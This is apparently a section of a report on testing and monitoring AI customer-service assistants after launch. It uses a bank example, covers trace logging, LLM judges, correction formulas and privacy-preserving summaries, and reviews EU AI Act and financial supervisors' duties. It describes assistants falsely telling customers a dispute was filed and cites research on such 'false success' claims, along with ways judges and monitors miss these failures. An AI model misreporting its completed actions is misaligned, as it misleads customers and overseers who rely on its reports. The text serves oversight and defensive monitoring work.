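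The hand-over failure rate is 9.5% over all 400 conversations, but 3% without the fraud cases. The overall average understates how often hand-overs fail in fraud cases, and it could have led the bank to reject the whole assistant. The bank instead takes fraud and lost cards out of the assistant's work. A button at the start of the chat sends these customers straight to staff. Some will ignore it, so the vendor adds a filter that hands over any conversation mentioning a scam, a lost card or an unknown payment. In a set of 100 new fraud conversations, the hand-over fails in 4.

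Before approving the launch, the bank's head of operational risk asks for two drills. In the first, the complaints team reconstructs a test conversation that somebody else picked, which takes three hours. In the second, the person on duty on a Sunday evening tries to switch the assistant off but can't, because only two engineers have the password. The bank fixes this and repeats the drill. Sharma reports a similar weakness with logs, in that companies have a retention policy but often no proof that anyone can retrieve the records.

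The bank then launches to 2% of its customers for four weeks, during which the assistant isn't allowed to freeze or cancel cards. The bank picks the customers at random, because volunteers may be more patient or more used to chatbots than the rest. These customers have 1,200 conversations a week, which staff can read in full in 60 hours. A single leak would end the trial the same day. The bank expands to 10% of customers only if the assistant meets the same conditions again in real conversations.

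The bank has good reason to repeat them. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group on AI tools inside the UK Home Office, states that a tool for summarising asylum cases had higher error rates in later samples than in its pilot.

Four weeks may be too short to judge the assistant's answers about fees. The trial would include about 480 fee conversations. With four wrong answers, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.9% and the assistant passes, but with five the limit is 2.2% and it fails. Even if the true rate is still 0.9%, five or more errors would occur by chance about two times in five. If the assistant fails in this way, the bank should extend the trial by a month before deciding that the assistant has become worse.

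### When a lighter gate is enough

Delaying a launch for review can also harm customers. If the assistant would save each customer five minutes, the bank's customers lose 15,000 hours in a three-week delay. GOV.UK Chat took two and a half years to develop and trial, according to Trendall. During that time, the government's helplines were receiving more than 100,000 calls a day. At 76% accuracy, the chatbot might already have been more useful to callers than waiting on hold for an hour.

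This objection is strong against a gate that treats every risk alike, but weaker against a limited launch, which lets some customers benefit while the bank is still learning. Testing can also be fairly quick, judging by Singapore's two to four weeks, and the vendor can keep building in the meantime. Most of the bank's delay in this example comes from repairing a leak and a hand-over fault, which it would otherwise have had to repair after they hurt somebody. Waiting made GOV.UK Chat more accurate, but testing was not the only cause, since Government Digital Service attributes part of the gain to advances in the underlying models.

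Some safeguards make a product worse in ordinary use. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and users in tests were happier with faster replies. The agency would have to redesign some of the safeguards before it could show the first words of an answer while the model is still generating the rest.

A lighter review is enough if the system can't take actions, sees no personal data, and makes only mistakes that are easy to correct, or if staff read each reply before it goes out. The furniture shop's assistant, which answers questions about delivery times and sofa sizes, meets the first three conditions. The shop could write a one-page record, test the assistant on a hundred questions from old emails, and spend an afternoon trying to make it promise a discount. IMDA accepts smaller test sets for organisations with few resources, and suggests repeating only the questions with doubtful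 answers.

The review can also be lighter for small updates. When the bank corrects one document, it can rerun the questions about that document the same morning. A new model or tool needs the full set of tests. Even one new line in the system prompt needs more than a light review, as Anthropic found when a single line about brevity made its programming assistant worse.

Even the shop should test its off switch and name the person who may use it. Both take less than an hour, and the shop will need them if its hundred questions miss a problem.

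## How can a deployer monitor behaviour after launch?

Suppose the bank's trial succeeds. The assistant now serves every customer, in 60,000 conversations a week, and has a new tool for disputing card payments to shops. A customer writes that her parcel never arrived. The assistant collects the details, calls the tool and replies that it has filed her dispute. But the dispute system had returned a message that the order number was missing, and no dispute was filed. She has no reason to complain until weeks later, when the money still hasn't come back and the deadline for disputing the payment may have passed.

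No test before launch covered this case. One reason Rao and colleagues give for monitoring is to catch outputs that nobody foresaw. To do that, a deployer first needs a usable record.

### What a trace must contain

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its format for generative AI divides a conversation into spans, each of which records one step, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call. If the vendor and the bank both use it, their records fit together. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for most of what the bank would need to explain the missing dispute:

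| Question after a failure | Field that answers it | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps belong together? | Conversation number | Yes, if the software has one |
| Which model replied? | Model requested and model that responded | Yes, if available |
| What instructions and messages did it receive? | System instructions, chat history | No |
| What did the search return? | Identifiers and scores of the documents | No |
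| What did the assistant try to do? | Name of the tool | Yes |
| What exactly did it send, and what came back? | Arguments and result of the tool call | No |
| What did the customer read? | Output messages | No |

With the default settings, the bank would learn that the assistant called the dispute tool at 14:05 and then wrote a 60-token reply. It would not see the message about the order number or the text of the reply. The format's error field would be empty because the dispute system returned a normal response.

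The field for retrieved documents requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If staff overwrite the fee schedule after the model has used it, the identifier leads to the new text, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model misread the schedule. The bank should give every version of a document its own identifier and keep the old versions.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still unfinished. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A vendor that advertises "OpenTelemetry support" may record very little, so the contract should list the fields the vendor must record.

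OpenTelemetry leaves conversation text out of traces by default because the text is bulky and often sensitive, and because engineers who need technical data shouldn't automatically see what customers wrote. For live systems that handle sensitive text, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. The deployer can then give far fewer people access to the text than to the rest of the trace.

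This separation also makes it easier to balance privacy against the need to keep records. A customer may complain months after a conversation, but the longer the bank stores the text, the more people a theft would expose. The bank could keep technical fields for two years, including whether each tool call produced a dispute number, and delete the text after six months unless a complaint is open. Once the text is deleted, the bank could still prove that it never filed the dispute, but it couldn't check what the customer had been told. These periods are examples, and some deployers are legally required to keep logs for a minimum period.

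### Reading conversations at random

With complete traces, staff can start reading conversations. Suppose 0.1% of conversations go wrong, or 60 a week. As with tests before launch, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Reading 3,000 a week would take 150 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs. Staff would still find only about three of the 60 failures, and the other 57 customers would get no help.

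Reading a random sample of conversations works well for estimating how often common faults occur, and it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. It's a poor way to find the customers affected by a rare fault.

### Adding an LLM judge

An LLM judge can go through every conversation. Assume that it flags 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

60 × 0.90 = 54 real failures

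59,940 × 0.02 ≈ 1,199 false alarms

Only one in 23 of the 1,253 flags is real, because good conversations outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. The judge still saves a great deal of work:

| Method | Conversations staff read | Hours a week | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random sample | 300 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Large random sample | 3,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Everything the judge flags | 1,253 | 63 | 54 |

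Reviewers who find nothing in 22 out of 23 conversations may stop reading carefully. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on a larger scale at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve teachers and pupils. In six months, MagicSchool's judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. On a set of artificial test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct.

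The company rewrote the judges' instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, and chose a suitable model for each of its 21 judges. It also ran most judges several times on each case and flagged the case only if every run agreed. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were correct.

Requiring repeated runs to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. If the bank ran its judge three times and the runs were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 2% to 0.02³, which is less than one in 100,000. But the share of real failures flagged would fall from 90% to 0.9³, or 73%, so the bank would miss 16 a week instead of six. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice both rates would change less.

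MagicSchool tested whether its stricter judges still flagged severe failures, and they flagged all 570 in the test set. However, staff had invented those cases and kept only the unmistakable ones. Some judges were tested on just 12 cases, so a judge with a perfect score could still miss up to a quarter of similar cases. The test is also very weak evidence that the judges catch subtle failures such as the missing dispute, in which every sentence of the reply looks fine.

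### Failures that judges overlook

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automated checks with human review for an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated checks caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch of simulated conversations and none of 23 defects in another.

Most of this was due to how the monitoring system was set up, as the paper acknowledges. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate didn't process the notes and reacted only to hangs and a few fixed checks. The judge's form also had just three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about the shopping cart or the order confirmation, 113 were filed under brand voice. The bank can avoid this fairly easily by giving its judge categories for wrong actions and unkept promises, and sending those flags to a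 person.

Other failures are harder to detect because they span several messages. In one test, a customer with drinks in her cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order anyway. A judge that grades only the last reply is given just a polite confirmation. Many of MagicSchool's judges are also given a single reply without the earlier conversation, so they would probably miss such errors. The exact percentages from the ordering agent won't apply to a bank, because the simulation deliberately included many difficult conversations.

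Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. When two of them independently checked 80 of these conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common.

The missing dispute is an example of what Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls false success, where the agent states that it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended in a false claim of success, 44% ended in an admission of failure or a transfer to staff, and the rest were ambiguous.

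Judges did badly at telling false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking, no combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident wording misled them. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, though it needs hundreds of labelled examples. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. Still, if the bank's judge catches 90% of failures in general, the bank shouldn't assume that it also catches 90% of unfiled disputes.

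The bank can detect this fault without a judge. Every night, a short program can list the conversations in which the assistant used the dispute tool and look for a matching entry for each in the dispute system. Staff then read only the conversations without a match. This check should find nearly every unfiled dispute at almost no cost, and the assistant's confident wording doesn't affect the result. It can't detect a wrong explanation of a fee, because that leaves no record to compare.

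Advani's data also suggests that customers could help catch false successes. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures were false successes, though this is a single setting and other differences may explain the low rate. The bank could still easily have the dispute system itself send a confirmation with a reference number, and tell customers to expect one.

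### Correcting the failure rate

Managers will want to know how often the assistant fails, and the judge's raw figure is misleading. It flags 2.1% of conversations when only 0.1% are bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

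For the bank this gives (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The formula gives the right answer here because the example assumes that the bank knows both error rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from conversations that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that takes this into account. Leaving out small adjustments, the standard error is

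√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − f)

Here p is the flagged share of n conversations, θ is the corrected failure rate, f is the false-alarm rate and c is the catch rate. The labelled set contains m₀ good and m₁ bad conversations. With 1,000 good and 100 bad conversations, the standard error is about 0.005, so the 95% interval extends about one percentage point on either side of the estimate. The bank would know only that between zero and roughly 650 customers a week get bad service.

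Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, the correction subtracts two almost equal numbers, so a tiny error in either greatly changes the result. The correction works much better for common faults. If 5% of answers left out a relevant charge, the interval would again be about one point either way, but a range of 4% to 6% is precise enough to act on.

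When failures are rare, the bank gets a better estimate by having staff read every flagged conversation. If they confirm 54 failures in a week and the judge catches 90% of failures, the estimated total is 54 / 0.9 = 60. The false-alarm rate no longer matters because staff have removed the false alarms. To measure the catch rate, the bank can mix 100 known failures into the conversations the judge checks. If the judge flags 90 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which puts the weekly total between 57 and 65. But invented failures are usually more obvious than real ones, so the true total could well be higher.

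Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction formula cannot help when the judge flags no failures, so only independent human review can show whether the failure rate is really zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) defines J as a judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The correction divides by J, so a weak judge magnifies every error. J can also change with the model under evaluation. When Fiedler had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A bank that moves to a new model snapshot and keeps the old error rates could make the same mistake, so it should label a fresh sample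 after each change of model.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate that people find in a random sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's results on that sample differ from its results on all traffic. Suppose people find errors in 5% of a sample, and the judge flags 6.4% of the sample but 7.4% of all conversations. The method then raises the estimate by up to one percentage point, depending on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of this kind and, according to Fiedler, shows that PPI++ gives more precise estimates than the 1978 formula from the same labels. But PPI++ needs a random sample of the bank's own traffic, which would contain hardly any rare failures. The older formula also works with a labelled set in which the bank has deliberately included many of them.

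### What the other signals miss

Judges and random reading aren't the bank's only sources of information. Each of the others has its own blind spot:

| Signal | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that customers notice | Customers who don't know they were misled, or who give up |
| Hand-overs to staff | Topics where the assistant gets stuck | Cases it wrongly treats as solved |
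| Samples of risky topics | Faults where the bank expects them | Faults everywhere else |
| Fixed test questions | Changes to the model, prompt or filters | Questions that aren't in the set |
| Comparison with the bank's records | Promised actions that never happened | Wrong answers that involve no action |
| Privacy-preserving summaries | New topics and growing patterns | Single cases and rare failures |

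If the hand-over rate falls from 12% to 8% after an update, the assistant may have improved, or it may have started claiming success where it used to ask for help. A dashboard will show an improvement either way. Staff can find out which happened by reading conversations on the topics where hand-overs fell most.

Reviewers can find many more failures in the same time by sampling risky topics, if the bank guesses correctly which topics are risky. If all 60 failures are among 600 conversations about disputes, reading a sample of 60 of those conversations would find about six failures. The bank could spend most of its reading time on five risky topics and keep a small random sample for everything else.

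Summaries can reveal topics that the bank didn't think to sample. The best-documented tool for this is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without people reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar answers, and a second model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a week of the bank's traffic would cost around $30.

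The published results leave out business customers, so the bank can't look up its own assistant in them. The bank or its vendor would have to build a similar tool. That tool probably wouldn't reveal the unfiled disputes directly, because the summary would read "customers dispute payments for undelivered goods", which sounds normal. But a few weeks later, a new group of customers asking what has happened to their disputes might appear. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, however serious.

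Comparing groups of conversations against a second signal may be more valuable. Anthropic looked for groups that its safety filters often flagged but a model had rated harmless. One such group was people asking for help with their CVs. The bank could use the same method to check whether a filter blocks customers who describe a scam caller's threats.

Anthropic (2026) reports that a badly phrased question can lead Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the original conversations. The bank can catch them more easily if a few authorised reviewers are allowed to check the categories against a few hundred traces.

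Personal details can leak from summaries of this type despite the privacy protection, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*. *Urania* (2025) describes an alternative that has a mathematical privacy guarantee but produces somewhat worse summaries. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it gives weaker protection to a customer who writes every week.

### From an alarm to an action

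A signal is useful only if someone has decided in advance what level calls for action. The judge's total number of flags is a poor alarm. If failures doubled from 60 to 120 a week, flags would rise from 1,253 to about 1,306, and chance alone often moves the weekly total by 35 or more. Confirmed failures would rise from 54 to 108, which is too large an increase to be explained by chance.

The nightly comparison with the dispute system allows an even tighter limit. If it usually finds two unfiled disputes a week, chance would produce six or more only about once in 60 weeks. An alarm set at six would therefore seldom go off without cause, yet a fault that affects 60 customers a week would set it off on the first day. The bank could agree on limits like these:

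| Alarm | Limit | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data in a reply | 1 case | Switch the assistant off |
| Disputes promised but not filed | 6 in a week | Withdraw the dispute tool and send these customers to staff |
| Confirmed failures after an update | Twice the usual number | Return to the earlier version |
| Wrong answers about one product | 3 in a day | Correct the document or hand the topic to staff |
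| Judge's verdicts on a fixed set of labelled conversations | Any clear shift | Check the judge before the assistant |

The last row is for faults in the monitoring itself. At MagicSchool, the share of outputs that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff spent considerable time establishing that a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge and that the products hadn't become worse. The bank should pin its judge to a snapshot, just as it pins the assistant's model.

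Every alarm needs a named person on call who is allowed to act without asking permission. If a fault starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the assistant will have had about 22,500 more conversations, assuming even traffic.

Withdrawing a permission is usually the best first step, as in the lost-card example. Without the dispute tool, the assistant can still explain how disputes work and pass the customer to staff. The vendor also has to remove the tool from the assistant's instructions, or the assistant may keep promising to file disputes.

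Returning to an earlier version makes sense when the trouble began with an update. The bank needs saved copies of that version's prompt, search settings, filters and model identifier. If it restores only the old model and keeps the new prompt, it launches a combination that nobody has tested. The documents need separate treatment, because restoring last month's fee schedule along with last month's prompt will make the bank quote the wrong fees again. The bank also can't return to the old version if the developer has retired the model snapshot.

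A full shutdown sends every customer to staff, so it suits faults whose extent the bank can't determine or whose harm it can't undo, such as a data leak. During the shutdown, the chat window should show a phone number and an honest message rather than an error.

These steps don't help customers the assistant has already misled. Air Canada's employee noted the chatbot's mistake so that the airline could correct it, but the passenger still had to go to a tribunal for the money. If the dispute fault lasted three weeks, it affected about 180 of the bank's customers. Traces let the bank identify them, file their disputes, and pay those who have missed a deadline. Without traces, it would have to contact all 1,800 people who asked about disputes in that time, or wait for complaints. Waiting would be unfair to customers who believed the assistant, because they have the least reason to complain.

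Staff should also turn each confirmed failure into a test conversation, so that the next update can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

### Why some checks have to come before the action

Monitoring finds a wrong answer after the customer has read it, when the bank can often still correct the mistake. But if the system sends a payment to the wrong account, the money may be gone by the time the judge reads the conversation. The bank therefore has to check actions that are hard to reverse before the system carries them out.

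Evidence of the mistake is often available at that point. Of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, 72% contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Most of the runs involved research questions, not customer service, so the shares may differ for a bank. But the missing dispute fits the pattern, because the message about the order number was in the model's input when it wrote its reply.

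Ordinary software can prevent that failure. The vendor can program the assistant so that the confirmation text comes from the dispute system and appears only with a valid dispute number. Similar rules in the bank's own systems can cap refund amounts or reject a transfer to an account the customer has never used.

Some decisions need more judgment than a rule can provide. Suppose the assistant grants 1,200 fee refunds a week and 1% of them are wrong. A judge with the same error rates as the one used for monitoring, checking each refund against the customer's account before payment, would hold back about 35 a week, of which 11 would be wrong. A member of staff could review those 35 in under two hours. The judge would raise about three flags for every wrong refund, compared with 23 for every real failure in monitoring, because errors are more common among refunds than among conversations in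 general. Each week, about 24 customers would wait a little longer for money they are owed, and one wrong refund would still go through.

Recovery is also harder when the assistant can take actions. If the system crashes after a refund and the vendor restores the assistant to an earlier point, the assistant may issue the refund again. Payment software normally prevents this by giving each request a unique key and ignoring any request that repeats a key. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request each time and may word it differently, so a key calculated from the text may not match the first one. The bank should derive the key from the fee it is refunding, so that its payment system blocks a second refund of the same fee.

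## Which monitoring duties are becoming binding, and on whom?

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. For stand-alone ones such as credit scoring, they start on 2 December 2027, so from then on the bank will have to monitor a tool that scores loan applicants. The Act doesn't require the bank to sample its support assistant's conversations, compare promised disputes with filed ones, or keep somebody on call, though financial supervisors may expect more than the Act requires.

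### How the AI Act divides the work

*Article 26*, the European Commission's online edition of that part of the EU AI Act, sets out the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system. The deployer must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. It must also assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them the authority to act. If it has reason to believe that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

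The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A bank doesn't break this rule if its vendor holds the logs and deletes them after 30 days. The Act places a matching duty on the provider, so the logs should still be kept for six months if the vendor is the provider, but they may not be if only the host of the underlying model has them.

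Providers have to do more. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Deployers have to inform providers "where relevant", but neither article specifies which data they must pass on or how often, so the contract has to specify both.

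The provider's monitoring must follow a written plan. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start. Three months is enough time for a provider to fill in the template, but not to rebuild a product that doesn't log the required data.

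The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents. These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits:

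| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

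A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. The Commission opened the draft for comment on 26 September 2025, after the Act's 2 August deadline for the guidance (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

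All these reporting periods start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. The monitoring duties are meant to prevent this, so it matters how much they require a company to check.

### One fault in a credit-scoring tool

Suppose the bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a vendor that sells it under its own name. The vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. In February 2028 an update makes the tool give more weight to postcodes. The bank receives 4,000 loan applications a month, including 200 from three districts where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. The approval rate there falls from 60% to 35%, so the bank refuses loans to 50 more people a month.

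The overall approval rate falls only from 60% to 58.75%. With 4,000 applications in each month, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so a fall of this size could easily be due to chance. For the three districts alone, the standard error is about five points and the fall is 25 points, which would almost never happen by chance. If the vendor's instructions tell the bank to check the overall approval rate every month, the bank could follow them and still miss the fault.

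The bank's analysts compare districts and find the fall on Monday 6 March. The bank now has reason to think the tool discriminates, so it must suspend the tool. Staff must then assess applications by hand. At half an hour each, 4,000 applications a month would take 2,000 hours, or about twelve full-time jobs, so the bank needs a plan for this work before it depends on the tool.

Next, the bank has to decide whether this is a serious incident. The European Commission's draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, but a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Interference with fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale. One of the draft's examples is almost exactly the bank's case, a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. If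 the same update had wrongly refused 50 people scattered at random across the country, each of them would have lost just as much, but the bank would probably have had nothing to report.

The bank informs the vendor and the authority the same day. The vendor then has until 21 March to report. If the bank and other customers use the tool in several countries, the fault might count as a widespread infringement, which would bring the deadline forward to 8 March. The draft's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, so it isn't clear that fair access to loans would count as one. A cautious vendor would send an incomplete report within two days.

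The vendor also has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. But until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. An engineer who tries to fix the fault on Monday afternoon by removing the postcode and overwriting the faulty version could therefore put the vendor in breach. The vendor should first save the faulty version with its settings and logs. If part of the tool runs on a language model behind an alias, the model's developer could replace the model without knowing that an investigation is under way.

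Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The 50 applicants can get their loans only if the bank finds them in its records and reassesses them, which the monitoring and reporting rules don't require.

### The same fault in the support assistant

Suppose a similar fault affects the support assistant, which can refund fees. The assistant receives customers' addresses with their account data. After a model update, it refuses refunds more often to people from the same three districts, even when their cases are as good as everyone else's.

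| Duty | Credit-scoring tool | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor operation | Bank | None under the AI Act |
| Keep logs for six months | Bank and vendor, for the logs each controls | None under the AI Act |
| Suspend if fundamental rights are at risk | Bank | None under the AI Act |
| Run a monitoring system with a written plan | Vendor | None under the AI Act |
| Report a serious incident | Vendor, after notice from the bank | None under the AI Act |
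| Report a personal data breach | Bank, if there was one | Bank, if there was one |
| Report a major IT incident to the financial supervisor | Bank, if the incident qualifies | Bank, if the incident qualifies |

The last two duties apply regardless of the system's risk class. EU data protection law requires a company to notify the data protection authority of most breaches within 72 hours of discovering them. The bank would have to do this if its assistant revealed one customer's payments to another, but no data has leaked in this case. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' IT, requires firms to report major incidents. A few dozen unfair refusals on a service that never went down would probably not qualify.

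The refusals may still be unlawful discrimination, and the bank could owe the customers money. But the AI Act doesn't require the bank to look for the pattern or tell anyone about it. Refunds are smaller than loans, which is a fair reason for lighter rules, but they can affect more people. At 1,200 refund decisions a week, the assistant decides more cases in a month than the credit tool does.

### Why banks can follow financial rules instead

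If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, the institution meets Article 26's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. It keeps the logs with the records that financial law requires. Article 26 makes this allowance only for "the monitoring obligation", so on the most natural reading, the institution still has to suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents.

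Lawmakers have an understandable reason for this: banks already have risk committees, internal auditors and a supervisor who inspects them, and a second set of procedures for the same tool could make it less clear who is responsible. But governance rules for banks cover risk in general and don't require a bank to compare approval rates between districts. A retailer that isn't regulated as a financial institution but uses AI to decide who can pay for a sofa in instalments would have to follow Article 26 directly, so its monitoring duty could be more explicit on paper than the bank's.

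A bank that builds its own credit tool is also its provider. It may then fit the required monitoring into its existing systems, as long as this protects people equally well. Under the Act, providers subject to equivalent EU reporting rules need to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this limit to credit scoring because of DORA. It refers to AI systems that are "considered financial entities", which presumably means the companies that provide them. If so, a software vendor outside the financial sector would still have to report every kind of serious incident. The difference is small for credit scoring, because discrimination is by far the most likely serious harm and remains reportable.

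DORA may help the bank more than the AI Act does in dealing with its vendor. Since January 2025, it has required that contracts for IT services supporting critical or important functions let the bank monitor, inspect and audit the supplier. A bank that classes its support assistant as part of such a function can cite DORA when it asks the vendor for traces.

### What financial supervisors expect

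Outside the EU, some supervisors ask for less detail than the AI Act but cover many more systems. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), so they cover even an ordinary support assistant. Institutions should make clear who is accountable, manage risks throughout a system's life, and match their effort to the level of risk.

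CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the guidelines also hold institutions accountable for the AI in their services when a third party develops, operates or provides it. A bank in Singapore therefore can't answer a question about a wrong reply by saying that the vendor has the traces. The guidelines don't oblige vendors to hand over the traces, but if every bank in the country has to ask for them, vendors have a commercial reason to agree.

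These are expectations rather than binding rules. Ignoring them isn't an offence in itself, though MAS can take it into account when judging how well an institution manages risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability from October 2028. Monitoring after launch falls mostly under the life-cycle controls, so a bank could have a named executive in charge of its assistant for a year before MAS expects working checks on what the assistant does.

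Institutions have had time to prepare. Life-cycle controls were already one of the four areas in the draft on which MAS consulted until January 2026 (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*). In March, MAS published a toolkit built around a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice (Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*). MAS may also issue more guidance on agents, which are systems that act on their own. It plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The bank's assistant, which files disputes and refunds fees, would be an obvious candidate for such guidance.

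The UK's Consumer Duty is binding and fits the refund case better, although it wasn't written for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced it in July 2023, and it requires firms to monitor their retail customers' outcomes, including whether some groups do worse than others. It expressly covers customer support, so a UK bank would have to look for unequal refunds whether staff, a script or a language model made the decisions. The duty doesn't specify how many conversations the bank must read, so the FCA would have to judge whether the bank had looked hard enough.

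Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), has a binding standard, CPS 230, that took effect in July 2025. It requires banks to identify their critical operations, manage the suppliers these depend on, and monitor those suppliers' performance. Customer enquiries count as a critical operation unless the bank can justify leaving them out. The standard mainly addresses whether the service keeps running, and an AI assistant can keep running while unfairly refusing refunds.

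The other supervisors have relied on general duties. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees how firms treat customers, reviewed 23 companies' use of AI in 2024 and stressed that their existing legal obligations applied to it. In June 2023, the US bank regulators issued joint guidance under which a bank stays responsible for activities it hands to a third party and should monitor that party throughout the relationship. This guidance isn't binding in itself, but examiners can criticise a bank for unsafe practices described in the guidance.

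| Supervisor | Instrument | Binding? | Would it make a bank look for unequal refunds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Consumer Duty | Yes | Yes |
| APRA | CPS 230 | Yes | Probably not, unless the fault disrupts operations |
| ASIC | General duties of licensed firms | Yes | Only indirectly |
| MAS | AI guidelines | No | Probably, from October 2028 |
| US bank regulators | Third-party guidance | No | Only as part of supervising the vendor |

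### A reporting duty for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, creates a monitoring duty for companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with the user over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the bank's assistant.

Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

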